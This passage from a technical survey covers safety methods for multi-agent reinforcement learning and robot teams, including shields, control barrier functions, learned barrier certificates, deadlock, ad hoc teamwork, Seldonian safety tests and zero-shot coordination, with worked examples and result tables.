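| Shield | Model | Information needed at execution | Guarantee |
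|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | Everything that can happen | All agents' positions and intended actions | No violations |
| Factored | The same, for each part of the map | The same, for each part of the map, plus requests at borders | No violations |
| Separate, shared observations | The same as centralised, with every joint action available | A description of the situation that is the same for all agents | No violations |
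| Separate, different observations | Also what each agent may observe | Each agent's own observations, with a fixed length of history | No violations, if the solver finds shields |
| Local, with a script | Also what each agent may observe | Each agent's own observations and its memory | No violations until a shield fails |
| Learned | None | The full state | Depends on the accuracy of the learned functions |

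An error in the model invalidates the guarantees that depend on it. Melcer and colleagues report that they wrote several versions of their models in 2022, each with "subtle but serious bugs", before they had accurate ones.

All the guarantees also require every teammate to obey its shield. Driver 1 may enter the junction only because driver 2's shield forbids driver 2 to enter. If a driver without a shield takes driver 2's place and enters one time in five, the two collide in 5% of rounds.

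A teammate with a shield can be just as dangerous as one without if it comes from another team. The choice of who has the right of way is arbitrary, so two separately built pairs of shields may assign it differently. If drivers from different pairs both have the right of way, they collide whenever both arrive and enter. In the 2024 experiments, Melcer and colleagues deliberately varied the shields between training runs, so pairing agents from different runs in a cross-play test would also have mixed incompatible shields.

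### Whether shields are too cautious

Agents that are allowed to take only actions certain to be safe may achieve little. In the experiments, how much this restriction limits them depends largely on what they can observe.

Dividing the shield usually lowered returns only modestly when both agents observed everything relevant to safety. On the four grid maps from 2022, with random starting positions, mean returns ranged from 73.1 to 83.2 with separate shields, 78.1 to 88.4 with a centralised shield and 77.3 to 89.1 with no shield. Melcer and colleagues call the performance comparable. However, on two of the maps, the mean return was lower with separate shields than with the centralised one by more than twice the standard error of the difference. In the 2024 tests, which used 50 training runs per method instead of 10, the gap remained on one of these maps and disappeared on the other.

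Shields can also increase reward by preventing mistakes. In a version of the ISR map where agents could see each other only within two units, teams with the 2024 shields had mean returns of 61.1 with arbitrary splits and 45.0 with the solver. Unshielded teams had a mean return of 5.6 and averaged 113 violations per 100 episodes.

Some of the caution comes from the design of the shield. Yang and Yoshida compared two scripts for a pair of agents that could see two cells in each direction on a 4 × 4 grid. Neither script led to any collisions or shield failures. Both agents reached their targets in 5% of runs with the more cautious script, which often forced them to stay where they were, and in 93% with the more permissive one.

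The objection is strongest when agents lack information they need. The table gives mean returns on Flashlight with random starting positions. The recharge time is in steps, and the numbers in brackets are violations per 100 episodes.

| Map and recharge time | Separate shields, no history | Separate shields, one step of history | Centralised shield | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6, 3 steps | 65.4 | 74.9 | 84.7 | 83.4 (7.2) |
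| 6 × 6, 6 steps | −23.8 | 30.0 | 76.9 | 83.5 (5.5) |
| 10 × 10, 2 steps | −52.4 | 57.2 | 16.9 | 43.2 (6.9) |
| 10 × 10, 4 steps | −171.7 | −55.1 | 38.9 | 49.8 (6.4) |

On the smaller map, the centralised shield prevented violations and reduced reward only slightly, so the safety rule itself is not very restrictive there. The separate shields reduced reward much more because each agent often does not know where the other is. On the larger map with a recharge time of four steps, the separate shields kept the team safe, but its return was negative.

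A longer history reduces this loss of return but makes shields harder to find. On the 6 × 6 map with a recharge time of six steps, a second step of history raised the mean return from 30.0 to 62.9. Finding shields for that map then took 273 seconds instead of 3, and the number of variables in the solver's problem rose from about 600,000 to 26 million.

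## Control barrier functions on teams of robots

Shields choose from a finite list of actions, but a robot's speed and steering vary continuously. Safety filters for robots therefore often use a control barrier function (CBF), a function $h$ of the state that is positive where the robots are safe and negative where they are not. The filter limits how fast $h$ may fall:

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h.$$

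Here $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$, and the constant $\alpha$ sets how conservative the constraint is. When the robots are far from danger, $h$ is large and they may approach each other quickly. As $h$ nears zero, the permitted rate of decrease shrinks to zero. The inequality implies $h(t) \ge h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, so a CBF enforces a hard constraint, meaning that a team that starts safe stays safe.

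A function counts as a CBF only if, in every state it marks as safe, the robots have some available command that satisfies the inequality. This requirement causes most of the difficulty with real robots.

### Half the responsibility each

Suppose two robots can set their velocities $u_1$ and $u_2$ directly and must keep their centres at least $D$ apart. Their positions are $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the distance between them is $d$. Then

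$$h = \|p_1-p_2\|^2 - D^2, \qquad \dot h = 2\,(p_1-p_2)\cdot(u_1-u_2).$$

Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the speeds at which each robot moves towards the other, with negative values for a retreat. The rate of change is then $-2d(v_1+v_2)$, and the safety condition becomes

$$v_1 + v_2 \le \frac{\alpha h}{2d}.$$

To check this sum, each robot would have to know what the other is about to do. The usual remedy gives each robot half of the allowance, $v_i \le \alpha h/(4d)$. If both comply, the sum is within the limit. Each robot then needs only the other's distance and direction, which it can measure with its own sensors. *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) uses this split in the hand-written filters against which it compares a learned controller.

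The filter corrects the proposed velocity $u_i^{\text{prop}}$ as little as possible:

$$\min_{u_i}\; \|u_i - u_i^{\text{prop}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad v_i \le \frac{\alpha h}{4d}.$$

This small optimisation is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve many times a second. Each neighbour adds one inequality. With a single neighbour, the filter does not change sideways movement and reduces the approach speed to the allowed limit.

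When two robots are 2 m apart, with $D = 1$ m and $\alpha = 1$ per second, $h$ is 3. The robots may close the gap at 0.75 m/s in total, or 0.375 m/s each. If one robot's policy outputs a velocity of 1 m/s straight towards the other, the filter reduces it to 0.375 m/s. If both robots always approach as fast as the filter allows, they are 1.45 m apart after one second and 1.07 m apart after three, and never reach 1 m.

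Suppose that robot 2 ignores the rule and approaches at 1 m/s. Robot 1 then has to retreat at 0.25 m/s to satisfy the full condition, but its half of the rule still lets it advance at 0.375 m/s. Even if robot 1 stands still, robot 2 breaks the minimum distance after one second. Under its half of the rule, robot 1 has to retreat only once the distance is below $D$, and then only slowly, at about 5 cm/s when the distance is 0.9 m.

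Robot 1 could instead enforce the whole condition alone. It would then have to measure robot 2's velocity and be able to retreat as fast as robot 2 advances.

Unlike separately built shields, the half rule tolerates some differences between robots that both follow it. If one uses $\alpha = 1$ and the other $\alpha = 3$, $h$ falls no faster than it would with a shared value of 2, so it stays positive.

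### Momentum and limited motors

Most robots control their acceleration or motor thrust and cannot change velocity instantly. Acceleration does not appear in the rate of change of the distance, so the filter needs a function that includes velocity. Zhang and colleagues' hand-written filters use

$$h = \dot h_0 + \alpha_0 h_0, \qquad h_0 = \|p_1-p_2\|^2 - D^2,$$

and apply the same limit to the rate of change of this new $h$. Each robot now has to observe its neighbour's velocity as well as its position.

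This formula leaves out the limits of the motors. Suppose the two robots are again 2 m apart with $D = 1$ m, but are approaching each other at a combined 2 m/s, and each can brake at only 0.5 m/s². They need 2 m to stop but have only 1 m. With $\alpha_0 = 10$, the formula still gives $h = 22$, which counts as safe, so it is not a valid CBF for these robots.

A formula can account for braking by limiting the closing speed to $\sqrt{4a_{\max}(d-D)}$, where $a_{\max}$ is each robot's maximum deceleration. In the example, this limit is 1.41 m/s. Such formulas exist for simple models of motion, but Zhang and colleagues point out that nobody has a systematic way to write them for teams with limited actuators. When they tested hand-written filters with $\alpha = 1$, the filters often required more than the motors could deliver, and the robots collided. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.1 made the robots about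 as safe as with the learned controller, but many failed to reach their goals.

### Certificates learned from experience

Neural networks can learn a barrier function when nobody can write one. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, train a barrier function and a control policy together. Both take only an agent's own state and its observation of nearby agents as input. Training penalises the pair of networks in three cases:

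- The barrier function is negative in a permitted starting state.
- It is positive in a dangerous state.
- It falls faster than the CBF inequality allows.

The last check depends on how the neighbours move, which the program estimates during training from successive states of the whole simulation. Qin and colleagues prove that if every agent's functions satisfy all three conditions everywhere, the team is safe without a central controller. They describe the barrier function as a contract between the agents.

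The proof assumes that the learned functions are correct, but training checks them only on sampled states. The paper gives a statistical bound on the error for new data from the same distribution as the training data. The bound does not cover states outside that distribution, which agents may reach when they run the finished controller. To reduce this mismatch, the program repeatedly collects new data with the latest controller.

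Qin and colleagues trained with 8 agents and tested with up to 1,024 by copying the networks. With 32 agents, their method was safer than MAMPS, which switches to a safe backup policy, and two reinforcement learning methods that penalised collisions. Unlike the two reinforcement learning methods, it had an exact model of the agents' motion. It did not reach 100% safety, which they attribute mainly to states in which the learned functions did not satisfy the CBF conditions.

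Their safety rate is also more lenient than the ones used so far, because it measures the share of *time* that each agent spends in safe states, averaged over agents. An agent in collision for 10 steps out of 1,000 scores 99%, but counts as unsafe under the usual per-agent safety rate, which the GCBF+ experiments use.

### GCBF+ and teams of any size

GCBF+ learns a graph control barrier function, $h$, in which each robot is a node with links to the neighbours and obstacles it can sense. A barrier condition limits how fast $h$ can fall, but it can't prevent a sudden drop from positive to negative when a new robot comes into range. GCBF+ requires a neighbour's influence on $h$ to fade to zero at the edge of the sensing range. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under this requirement, one valid function can certify a team of any size.

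Training uses information that the robots will not have later. It repeats four steps:

1. The program runs the current policy. It labels a state as unsafe if it contains a collision, and as safe if no collision follows within a fixed number of steps. It leaves other states unlabelled.
2. A central quadratic program, which sees every robot, finds the safe joint action closest to the one proposed by a simple goal-seeking controller.
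3. The program trains $h$ to match the labels and satisfy the CBF inequality.
4. It trains a local policy to imitate the central program's actions.

The labels deal with the momentum problem, because a robot moving too fast to stop does not count as safe even if it has not collided yet. For most kinds of robot, the program looked 32 steps ahead, or about a second. When Zhang and colleagues reduced this to 4 steps in a test, the safety rate dropped.

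At execution, each robot runs only the local policy, without the central program that enforced the constraint in training. The safety that program provided carries over only to the extent that a policy with local information can imitate the program.

Besides flying drones, Zhang and colleagues ran simulations with five models of motion. They trained with 8 robots and tested the result of each of three training runs from 32 random starts. In teams of more than 1,000 robots, over 80% never collided. At 80%, about 200 robots in a team of 1,024 would collide at least once per test.

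Crowding explains part of this. In training, each two-dimensional robot with momentum started with an average of about 0.3 others within sensing range. In the most crowded test of this model, with 1,024 robots, the average was about 13. In another two-dimensional test, with 1,024 robots and 128 obstacles but a much larger area and only simple models of motion, more than 98% of robots reached their goals without a collision. Each robot in that test started with an average of about 0.8 others in range.

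The main learned baseline was InforMARL, a version of MAPPO that rewards robots for reaching goals and penalises collisions. With GCBF+, the share of robots that were safe and reached their goals was about 45% higher on the two more realistic models, a car and a small drone. Hand-written filters with a central quadratic program could not run with more than 32 robots.

### The assumption that neighbours follow the same policy

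In GCBF+, each robot's inequality includes its neighbours' actions. The two-robot rule divides the required correction equally, but the learned policy can divide it in any way that worked in training. A robot can't see what its neighbours are about to do, but according to Zhang and colleagues, the inequality holds without messages if all the other robots use the policy from training. *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (Bousias, Lindemann and Pappas, 2025) likewise states that guaranteeing one agent's safety requires its neighbours' cooperation, and that graph-based methods obtain this by giving every agent the same policy.

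One controller in the GCBF+ comparisons lacks this knowledge. It uses model predictive control, planning several steps ahead on the assumption that neighbours keep their current velocity. Its predictions were often wrong for robots that could change velocity instantly, so its safety rate for them was particularly low. For robots with momentum, the predictions were better and the safety rate was higher, but still well below that of GCBF+.

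Robots from two separately trained teams would have different barrier functions and might divide the work of avoiding a collision differently. The half rule tolerates different values of $\alpha$ only if both robots use the same $h$, so this tolerance does not extend to robots from separate teams.

For the theory to hold, Zhang and colleagues also assume that a robot's sensing range is long enough for it to always avoid an obstacle it has just detected. The two robots approaching head-on in Def-MARL's particle tasks would violate this assumption.

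Even when neighbours cooperate and sensors reach far enough, the learned function may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues say that proving a neural network correct in every state is difficult, if not impossible, and they call the function GCBF+ learns a *candidate* barrier function. Bousias and colleagues try to reduce errors in unfamiliar states by building symmetry into the networks. If a whole scene rotates by 90 degrees, the safe action should rotate with it, so the network doesn't have to learn each orientation separately. They report better safety and task success in simulation than earlier methods, but the learned function still has no proof that it is correct.

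### DGPPO and barriers without a model

GCBF+ needs a model of how the robots move and a controller that can already reach the goals when there is nothing to avoid. DGPPO (discrete graph CBF proximal policy optimisation), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, needs neither. It learns the task policy and the barrier function together.

DGPPO uses the opposite sign convention, with negative values for safe states. Its barrier function is the worst value of the constraint function $h$ that will occur from step $k$ onwards if the team keeps its present policy:

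$$B(x^k) = \max_{t \ge k} h(x^t).$$

The worst value from the next step onwards cannot be higher than the worst value from now onwards, so $B$ never increases under that policy. It therefore satisfies the CBF condition for systems that move in steps:

$$B(x^{k+1}) \le (1-a)\,B(x^k), \qquad 0 < a < 1.$$

When $B = -1$, setting $a = 0.3$ limits the next value to −0.7 or less, while $a = 1.2$ allows it to reach 0.2, which is unsafe. In tests, $a = 1.2$ produced an unsafe policy, and $a = 0$, which never lets $B$ rise, made the team overcautious. Values between 0 and 1 gave results similar to one another. The same limit on $a$ applies to the two-robot rule when the robots update their velocities at intervals, where $a$ is $\alpha$ times the interval. With $\alpha = 1$ per second, they must update more than once a second to keep $a$ below 1.

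DGPPO can learn $B$ the way a critic learns to predict reward. The update improves task performance when a sampled action satisfies the condition, and otherwise reduces the violation. At execution, each agent runs its policy without a filter. Unlike Def-MARL, DGPPO uses its prediction of the worst future value only in training.

The proof that $B$ is a barrier function applies to a deterministic policy. DGPPO therefore runs each policy twice during training, once with random actions to explore and once with only the most probable actions to learn $B$. When Zhang and colleagues used the random runs for both purposes, safety and task performance fell. The learned barrier does not apply if a developer samples actions at execution instead of always taking the most probable one.

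DGPPO's theory gives each agent its own barrier function by assuming that the agent's local observation determines its worst future constraint value. This assumption is false whenever that value depends on something outside the agent's view, and the network then learns an average, as Def-MARL's critic does.

Zhang and colleagues tested DGPPO on seven tasks with three agents, and on one of those tasks with five and seven agents as well. Its safety rate was close to 100%, about as high as that of the most cautious baselines, and it performed the tasks about as well as baselines that ignored safety. The baselines were MAPPO-Lagrangian and InforMARL with several penalty weights, and their results depended strongly on the settings. On one task, replacing the learned barrier with the plain constraint function lowered the safety rate by about 15%. These teams are much smaller than those in the GCBF+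 tests, so the results are weak evidence about how DGPPO would perform with large teams.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions*, train a team with MAPPO, freeze its policy, and then train a second network to add a correction to each action. The second network imitates a quadratic program, so the agents do not have to solve one at execution. The researchers claim in the abstract that the method "consistently achieves zero-violation safety constraints", but they report a violation rate of 3.3% in the results. The rate was 31.2% for MAPPO alone, 8.4% for MAPPO-Lagrangian and 2.3% for MACPO.

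It is unclear what these percentages measure. The text defines the violation rate as one minus the share of landmarks that the agents cover. The new method's agents covered 82.9%, which would give a violation rate of 17.1%. MACPO's agents covered only 72.7%, so the correction may offer a better compromise between safety and the task. However, the experiment does not support a claim of zero violations.

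### When the constraints conflict

A robot with several neighbours has to satisfy several inequalities at once, and sometimes no command satisfies them all. Robots that set their velocities directly and follow the half rule avoid this problem, because standing still satisfies every inequality as long as all the distances are safe. The problem appears when neighbours do not cooperate. If two robots, each 2 m away, approach a third from opposite sides at 1 m/s, the third has to retreat from both at 0.25 m/s, which is impossible.

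Momentum can make safety constraints conflict even when robots cooperate. The middle vehicle of three in a line may have to brake hard to avoid hitting the one in front, while the one behind is too close to stop in time if the middle one brakes. The quadratic program then has no solution, so the filter needs a rule for what to do instead.

One response is to brake as hard as possible. Zhang and colleagues tested such a filter on robots with momentum, using the formula that includes braking distance. Almost all the robots stayed safe, but they braked so often that few reached their goals. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the remaining collisions occurred because the filter acts in steps, while its proof assumes continuous control.

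Another option is to relax the inequality and penalise each violation heavily. GCBF+ does this in the central program during training, so that the program always returns an action for the policy to imitate. That action may be unsafe while the relaxation is in use. Zhang and colleagues note that once the barrier function satisfies all its training conditions, the program can be solved on the sampled states without the relaxation. This does not cover states outside the sample.

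*Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) tries to prevent such conflicts by training agents to avoid situations in which more than two robots converge. If several do come close, the method prioritises the pair that most urgently needs a correction, and a safety filter then adjusts their actions. Prioritising one pair may mean neglecting another, so the team's safety depends partly on the learned policy keeping such meetings rare.

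### Deadlock

Robots can also satisfy every constraint and still fail at their task. Suppose the two robots in the first example have to swap places, and each one's proposed velocity points straight at the other. The smallest correction only reduces that velocity, without adding sideways movement. The robots slow down as $h$ approaches zero and end up just over 1 m apart, where they stay safe but never pass each other.

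The filter uses only the current moment, so it does not plan a detour now to make progress later. In the GCBF+ tests, the share of robots that reached their goals fell as the area became more crowded. Zhang and colleagues think deadlocks are a likely cause, because the goal-seeking controller that GCBF+ builds on cannot resolve them. InforMARL's robots still almost always reached their goals, but their safety rate dropped sharply. Deng and colleagues also warn of deadlocks, particularly in narrow passages.

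Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a planner above the controller. The method Guo and colleagues published in June 2026 uses such a planner, a learned policy that sets short-term goals (subgoals) for the fixed controller. They train it with a centralised critic.

For each neighbour, the controller adds a variable $\mu$ for the remaining safety margin, which turns the inequality $h \le 0$ (negative values are safe here) into the equation $h + \mu = 0$. The states that satisfy all these equations form the constraint manifold, and the controller calculates which commands keep the robot on it without solving a quadratic program. As $\mu$ approaches zero, so does the rate at which it can change, which has the same effect as the CBF's limit on $h$. Training took 8 to 10 hours, compared with more than five days for a version with quadratic programs.

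Guo and colleagues prove that the whole team stays safe if every robot starts on its manifold and always has a command that can produce the required correction. The middle robot in the last section's example has no such command. In the proof, each robot cancels the effect of its neighbours' movements, as robot 1 does when it retreats at 0.25 m/s. To do so exactly, it has to know their accelerations as well as their velocities, because the required separation depends on the closing speed. It cannot work out those accelerations from its neighbours' positions and velocities.

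The separation also assumes that both robots can brake. If two robots approach each other at a combined 2 m/s and each can brake at 1 m/s², the controller reserves 1 m for braking. If only one brakes, they need 2 m.

The table gives the share of robots that stayed safe and, after the slash, the share that stayed safe and reached their goals. All three versions use the same basic controller to steer towards a point.

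| Task | No safety controller | Manifold controller | Manifold controller and learned subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| LidarSpread | 32.2% / 32.2% | 97.6% / 49.2% | 99.8% / 87.3% |
| LidarTarget | 62.4% / 59.9% | 98.8% / 71.0% | 99.7% / 71.9% |
| LidarLine | 33.3% / 33.1% | 96.9% / 48.2% | 99.7% / 85.8% |
| LidarBicycle | 61.0% / 59.2% | 97.2% / 54.7% | 98.6% / 64.7% |
| LinearDrone | 74.4% / 40.0% | 99.6% / 42.9% | 99.8% / 93.7% |
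| CrazyFlie | 74.2% / 74.2% | 98.6% / 94.9% | 99.9% / 99.2% |

On three of the tasks, learned subgoals raised the success rate by more than 35 percentage points, which suggests that many robots had been getting stuck or taking poor routes without them. On LidarTarget, the subgoals made almost no difference. Guo and colleagues also report higher safety and success rates than DGPPO, InforMARL and MAPPO-Lagrangian on all six tasks, though those three methods do not need a model of the robots' motion.

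The manifold controller alone left between 0.4% and 3.1% of robots unsafe, despite the proof. Adding learned subgoals reduced violations on every task, probably by keeping robots out of situations the controller handles badly. The measured safety therefore depends partly on the learned policy, although the proof holds for any subgoals. Guo and colleagues attribute the violations that remain in the full method to control in discrete steps, limited sensing, and robots that consider only their nearest neighbours, none of which the proof covers.

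Guo and colleagues trained with three robots and tested with up to 21 on a map of the same size. Their method's safety rates stayed close to 100%, while those of the learned baselines fell. All the robots in these tests used the same controller.

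## Keeping constraints with teammates never met in training

At the blind junction, a driver who enters with probability 0.2 collides in 1% of rounds with a partner who does the same, which exactly meets the budget of 0.01. If a new partner always enters, they collide whenever both cars arrive and the first driver enters, which happens in $0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.05$ of rounds. This is five times the budget, even though the first driver's policy has not changed.

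Drivers from perfectly safe teams can do even worse when the teams are mixed. Two separately trained pairs, like separately built shields, may assign the right of way differently, each with one driver who always enters and one who always waits. If the two drivers who always enter meet, they collide in 25% of rounds. The other two drivers always wait, so they never collide, but no car gets through. The average collision rate of the mixed pairs, 12.5%, is not representative of either pair.

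### Ad hoc teamwork and teammate types

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of designing an agent that can cooperate with unfamiliar teammates without preparation. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, characterise it by three assumptions:

- The agent and its teammates have no opportunity to agree on roles or train together beforehand.
- The agent cannot change its teammates' policies, although its actions may influence theirs.
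- All of them share a common objective, and any individual goals do not conflict with it.

The third assumption rules out saboteurs, but a well-meaning partner can still be dangerous. For example, a driver who always enters may want both cars to cross safely but expect the other driver to wait.

Many methods describe possible teammates by types, which are models of how a teammate chooses its actions. An expert can write these models, or a program can learn them from data. The agent updates the probability of each type on its list based on what it observes. *Making Friends in the Dark* (Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues, 2023) extends this approach to an agent that sees neither the full state nor its teammates' actions. The agent works out from its own observations which of several known combinations of task and teammates it faces.

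These methods assume that the real teammate behaves like one of the listed types. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the agent must divide them among the listed types even when none fits. If a driver's list contains only partners who never enter and partners who enter one time in five, observing a partner who always enters can at most make the driver certain that the partner is the second type. The driver would then enter with probability 0.2 and exceed the budget fivefold.

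### A statistical test before deployment

*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) adds an explicit constraint to this problem. Its motivating example is a warehouse in which a developer controls one robot while the others, some cautious and some reckless, run proprietary software. Thomas and colleagues introduced the Seldonian approach in 2019. It allows an algorithm to return a policy only if data show, with a chosen confidence, that the policy satisfies the constraint.

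The developer supplies candidate policies for the agent, a list of teammate types, and records of earlier runs with the actual teammates. Each record contains the states, everyone's actions and the rewards, and the developer must know which policy the agent was following at the time. The constraint concerns a quantity $g$ that should be high, such as agreement between agents, and requires its expected total to reach a minimum $d$. The method has five steps:

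1. Divide the records into two parts.
2. Use the first part to estimate how the environment responds to actions, and to find the type that best explains each teammate's behaviour.
3. Use the second part to estimate, from each recorded run, what $g$ would have been under each candidate.
4. Calculate a lower bound on each candidate's expected $g$ at the required confidence, and reject candidates whose bound is below $d$.
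5. Return the remaining candidate with the highest estimated reward, or report that there is no solution.

The third step has to predict the results of a policy that may never have run with these teammates. It does this by reweighting the records, which is known as importance sampling. Let $a_t$ be the agent's action, $b_t$ the teammates' actions and $\mu$ the teammates' policy. The weight of a run is its probability under the candidate divided by its probability under the old policy:

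$$\prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)\,\mu(b_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)\,\mu(b_t \mid s_t)} \;=\; \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The teammates' policy cancels out, so the calculation does not need it. Suppose the records come from a driver who entered the junction 50% of the time and a partner who entered 20% of the time, and they collided in 2.5% of rounds. For a candidate that enters with probability 0.2, each collision has a weight of $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$, which gives the correct rate of 1%.

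Over long runs, the weights vary so much that the estimates become very noisy. Zorzi and colleagues therefore use a doubly robust estimator, which adds predictions from the model of the environment and the teammates:

$$\hat g = \sum_t \gamma^t \Big[ w_t\big(g_t - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big) + w_{t-1}\hat V(s_t) \Big].$$

Here $w_t$ is the weight up to step $t$, $\hat Q$ predicts the future total of $g$ after an action, and $\hat V$ is the average of $\hat Q$ over the candidate's actions. Errors in $\hat Q$ cancel on average because $\hat V$ contains the same errors. Good predictions make the estimate less noisy, and bad ones make it noisier but don't shift its average.

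### When the real teammate is not on the list

The types enter the estimator only through $\hat Q$ and $\hat V$, so two cases have different consequences.

In the first case, the unlisted teammate took part in the recorded runs and has not changed since. The method chooses the wrong type, so its predictions are poor, but the estimate is still correct on average. If the partner at the junction enters with probability 0.6, collisions occur in 7.5% of the recorded rounds. Reweighting those rounds gives 3% for the candidate, its true rate, even if no listed type enters with probability 0.6. An incomplete list therefore mainly increases the amount of data needed, because noisier estimates make it harder for any candidate to pass.

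In the second case, the new partner arrives after the developer has collected the records. The two $\mu$ terms in the weight belong to different partners and no longer cancel. If the partner in the records entered one time in five and the new one always enters, the test still estimates a collision rate of 1%, while the true rate is 5%. Adding the new partner's type to the list would not help, because the method would still choose the type that best fits the old records.

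Zorzi and colleagues state that, for the cancellation to hold, teammates must not respond to the agent's change of policy and must behave the same way after data collection as during it. A human driver who becomes more careful or more aggressive after a few rounds with the new policy violates the first condition. The guarantee therefore covers only teammates who appear in the records, even if the agent never met them in training.

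The guarantee also concerns an average constraint. At 95% confidence, at most one dataset in 20 should lead the test to approve a policy whose true average breaks the limit. Constrained training tends to produce policies that exactly meet their budget, and these will usually fail the test, so a developer would need to train candidates with a stricter budget than the test uses.

One of the proofs has a gap. Zorzi and colleagues calculate the lower bound in two ways: with an empirical Bernstein inequality, which holds for any number of runs, and with Student's $t$, which is exact only if the estimates are normally distributed. The Bernstein inequality requires non-negative estimates, so they add a constant meant to ensure this. Their proof assumes that no weight exceeds 1, but an action's weight is above 1 whenever the candidate is more likely to choose it than the old policy was. In the junction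 example, waiting has a weight of $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$, and ten waits in a row have a weight of about 110. When weights exceed 1, the constant can be too small for the inequality to apply.

### Results in three games

Zorzi and colleagues tested the method in three games, each with between one and two teammates whose policies stayed the same from data collection to use:

- In *Chain World*, three agents advance along a chain of ten states if they all choose the same one of two actions. The constraint sets a minimum for agreement, at 85% confidence. The datasets contained between 20 and 2,000 episodes.
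- In a two-player version of *Blackjack*, the game proceeds normally only if both players choose to draw a card or both choose to stop. The constraint again concerns agreement, at 95% confidence, with up to 10,000 episodes.
- In *Level-Based Foraging*, two agents collect food, some of which may require both of them. The constraint is a minimum expected reward, at 95% confidence, also with up to 10,000 episodes.

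None of these constraints is based on the number of collisions, although the warehouse example is about avoiding them. The players in Blackjack see all the cards, so the game does not test decisions based on local information.

In every game, the real teammates followed policies on the list of types. In Chain World, the method never chose a policy that broke the constraint, while a baseline that picked the candidate with the highest estimated reward did so in 10% to 25% of cases. In Blackjack, the method needed at least 5,000 episodes to approve policies regularly, and with very small datasets and Student's $t$, it occasionally approved a bad one. In Level-Based Foraging, it found an acceptable policy about 75% of the time with 10,000 episodes and Student's $t$, and never approved a bad one. However, the foraging experiment used only 30 runs for each dataset size, and zero bad approvals in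 30 runs is compatible with an error rate of up to about 9.5%. Runs that returned no policy also count as runs without a bad approval.

An alternative estimator that uses only the weights almost never approved any policy. It avoids the gap in the proof because it cannot give a negative estimate when $g$ is never negative, but it needs far more data.

Collecting the data can be dangerous. In Blackjack and foraging, the method rarely found a solution unless the old policy took random actions at least 30% of the time. With a real hazard, those random actions would put the actual teammates at risk. The junction driver who enters half the time to collect data causes 25 collisions in 1,000 rounds, although the budget allows only 10. The method also calculates $\hat Q$ exactly for every state and action, which is feasible for the 31,000 or so combinations in the foraging game but not for most robots.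 Zorzi and colleagues tried using neural networks instead, without success.

### Zero-shot coordination and arbitrary conventions

Zero-shot coordination is a special case of ad hoc teamwork in which the agents have identical rewards but come from separate training runs. Researchers usually test it by cross-play. The main obstacle is that a task may have several equally good but incompatible solutions. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two players who must pick the same one of five cards. One training run may produce players who always pick green, and another may produce players who always pick purple. Players from the same run succeed together but fail when paired with a player from the other run. The right of way at the junction is the same kind of convention.

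Other-play removes such conventions by randomly relabelling interchangeable parts of the task for each agent during training. If the two roads at the junction are interchangeable, the drivers cannot learn that the first road has priority. The natural solution within the budget is then for each driver to enter with probability 0.2. Drivers from different runs who learn this policy collide in 1% of rounds when they meet, so their constraint holds in cross-play. However, they get less traffic through than a pair with a convention can within the same budget. A partner who always enters still breaks the constraint.

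Removing conventions can also leave agents with no way to choose among equally good options. Benintendi and colleagues therefore train agents to look at task-relevant objects and at what their partner is looking at. Their method, MATE, had the highest cross-play rewards in all three test games. But each agent receives a map of its partner's attention at every step, so the partner needs to transmit a compatible map during execution.

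### Training with many kinds of partner

Another approach exposes an agent to many different partners during training. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) generate these partners by penalising particular states:

1. The program picks one or a few states that agents have already visited, such as a cell in a corridor. It increasingly favours states that agents can avoid without losing much reward.
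2. It trains a partner policy on a version of the task with a penalty for going near these states, which forces the partner to find another way to do the job.
3. It trains the main policy on the original task, half the time with copies of itself and half the time with these partners.
4. After training, it keeps only the main policy.

Safe reinforcement learning often uses the same kind of penalty to keep agents out of dangerous states. Kang and colleagues use it only to make the partners behave differently from one another.

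In one task, four agents start in the middle of a small grid and have to reach four different goals, which can be divided among them in 24 ways. Agents trained with the baseline, IPPO, which uses only copies of the agent as partners, had a mean return of 990 with their own team and 77 in cross-play. With state blocking, the figures were 982 and 957.

The method also helped in Overcooked, a cooking game, but less consistently. In a kitchen where neither agent can finish a dish alone, return in cross-play fell from 200 to 10 for IPPO, but only from 193 to 160 for state blocking. In another kitchen, state blocking's return fell by about a third, from 246 to 168. State blocking took an average of 2 hours 27 minutes to train per kitchen, compared with 1 hour 33 minutes for IPPO.

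These returns are averages over many pairs from ten training runs, so they could hide a pair that works badly together. The training objective also averages over partners, so if a cost and a budget were added to it, safe runs with one partner could offset violations with another.

### Inferring a hidden partner or its physical limits

An agent that can recognise its partner can use different policies for different partners. Recognition is harder when the partner is often out of sight. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a method called PIP, which uses pooled information only in training. One network sees both agents' views and is used to train a second network to recognise partner behaviour from a single view. The second network's model then generates varied partners for training. The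 agent also learns to predict where an unseen partner is and what it will do next, with the partner's true positions and actions as the correct answers during training. At execution, the agent has only its own observations.

Yang and colleagues tested PIP in Burrito, a cooking game in which each agent saw a 7 × 7 window around itself. They paired it with 12 partner policies it had not met in training. On the most open map, PIP's mean reward was 249.0, compared with 165.5 for the best alternative. On a map that forces the agents to cooperate, the scores were 25.4 and 24.0, a difference much smaller than the statistical uncertainty. Switching off PIP's predictions reduced the reward most with the partners that were most often out of view.

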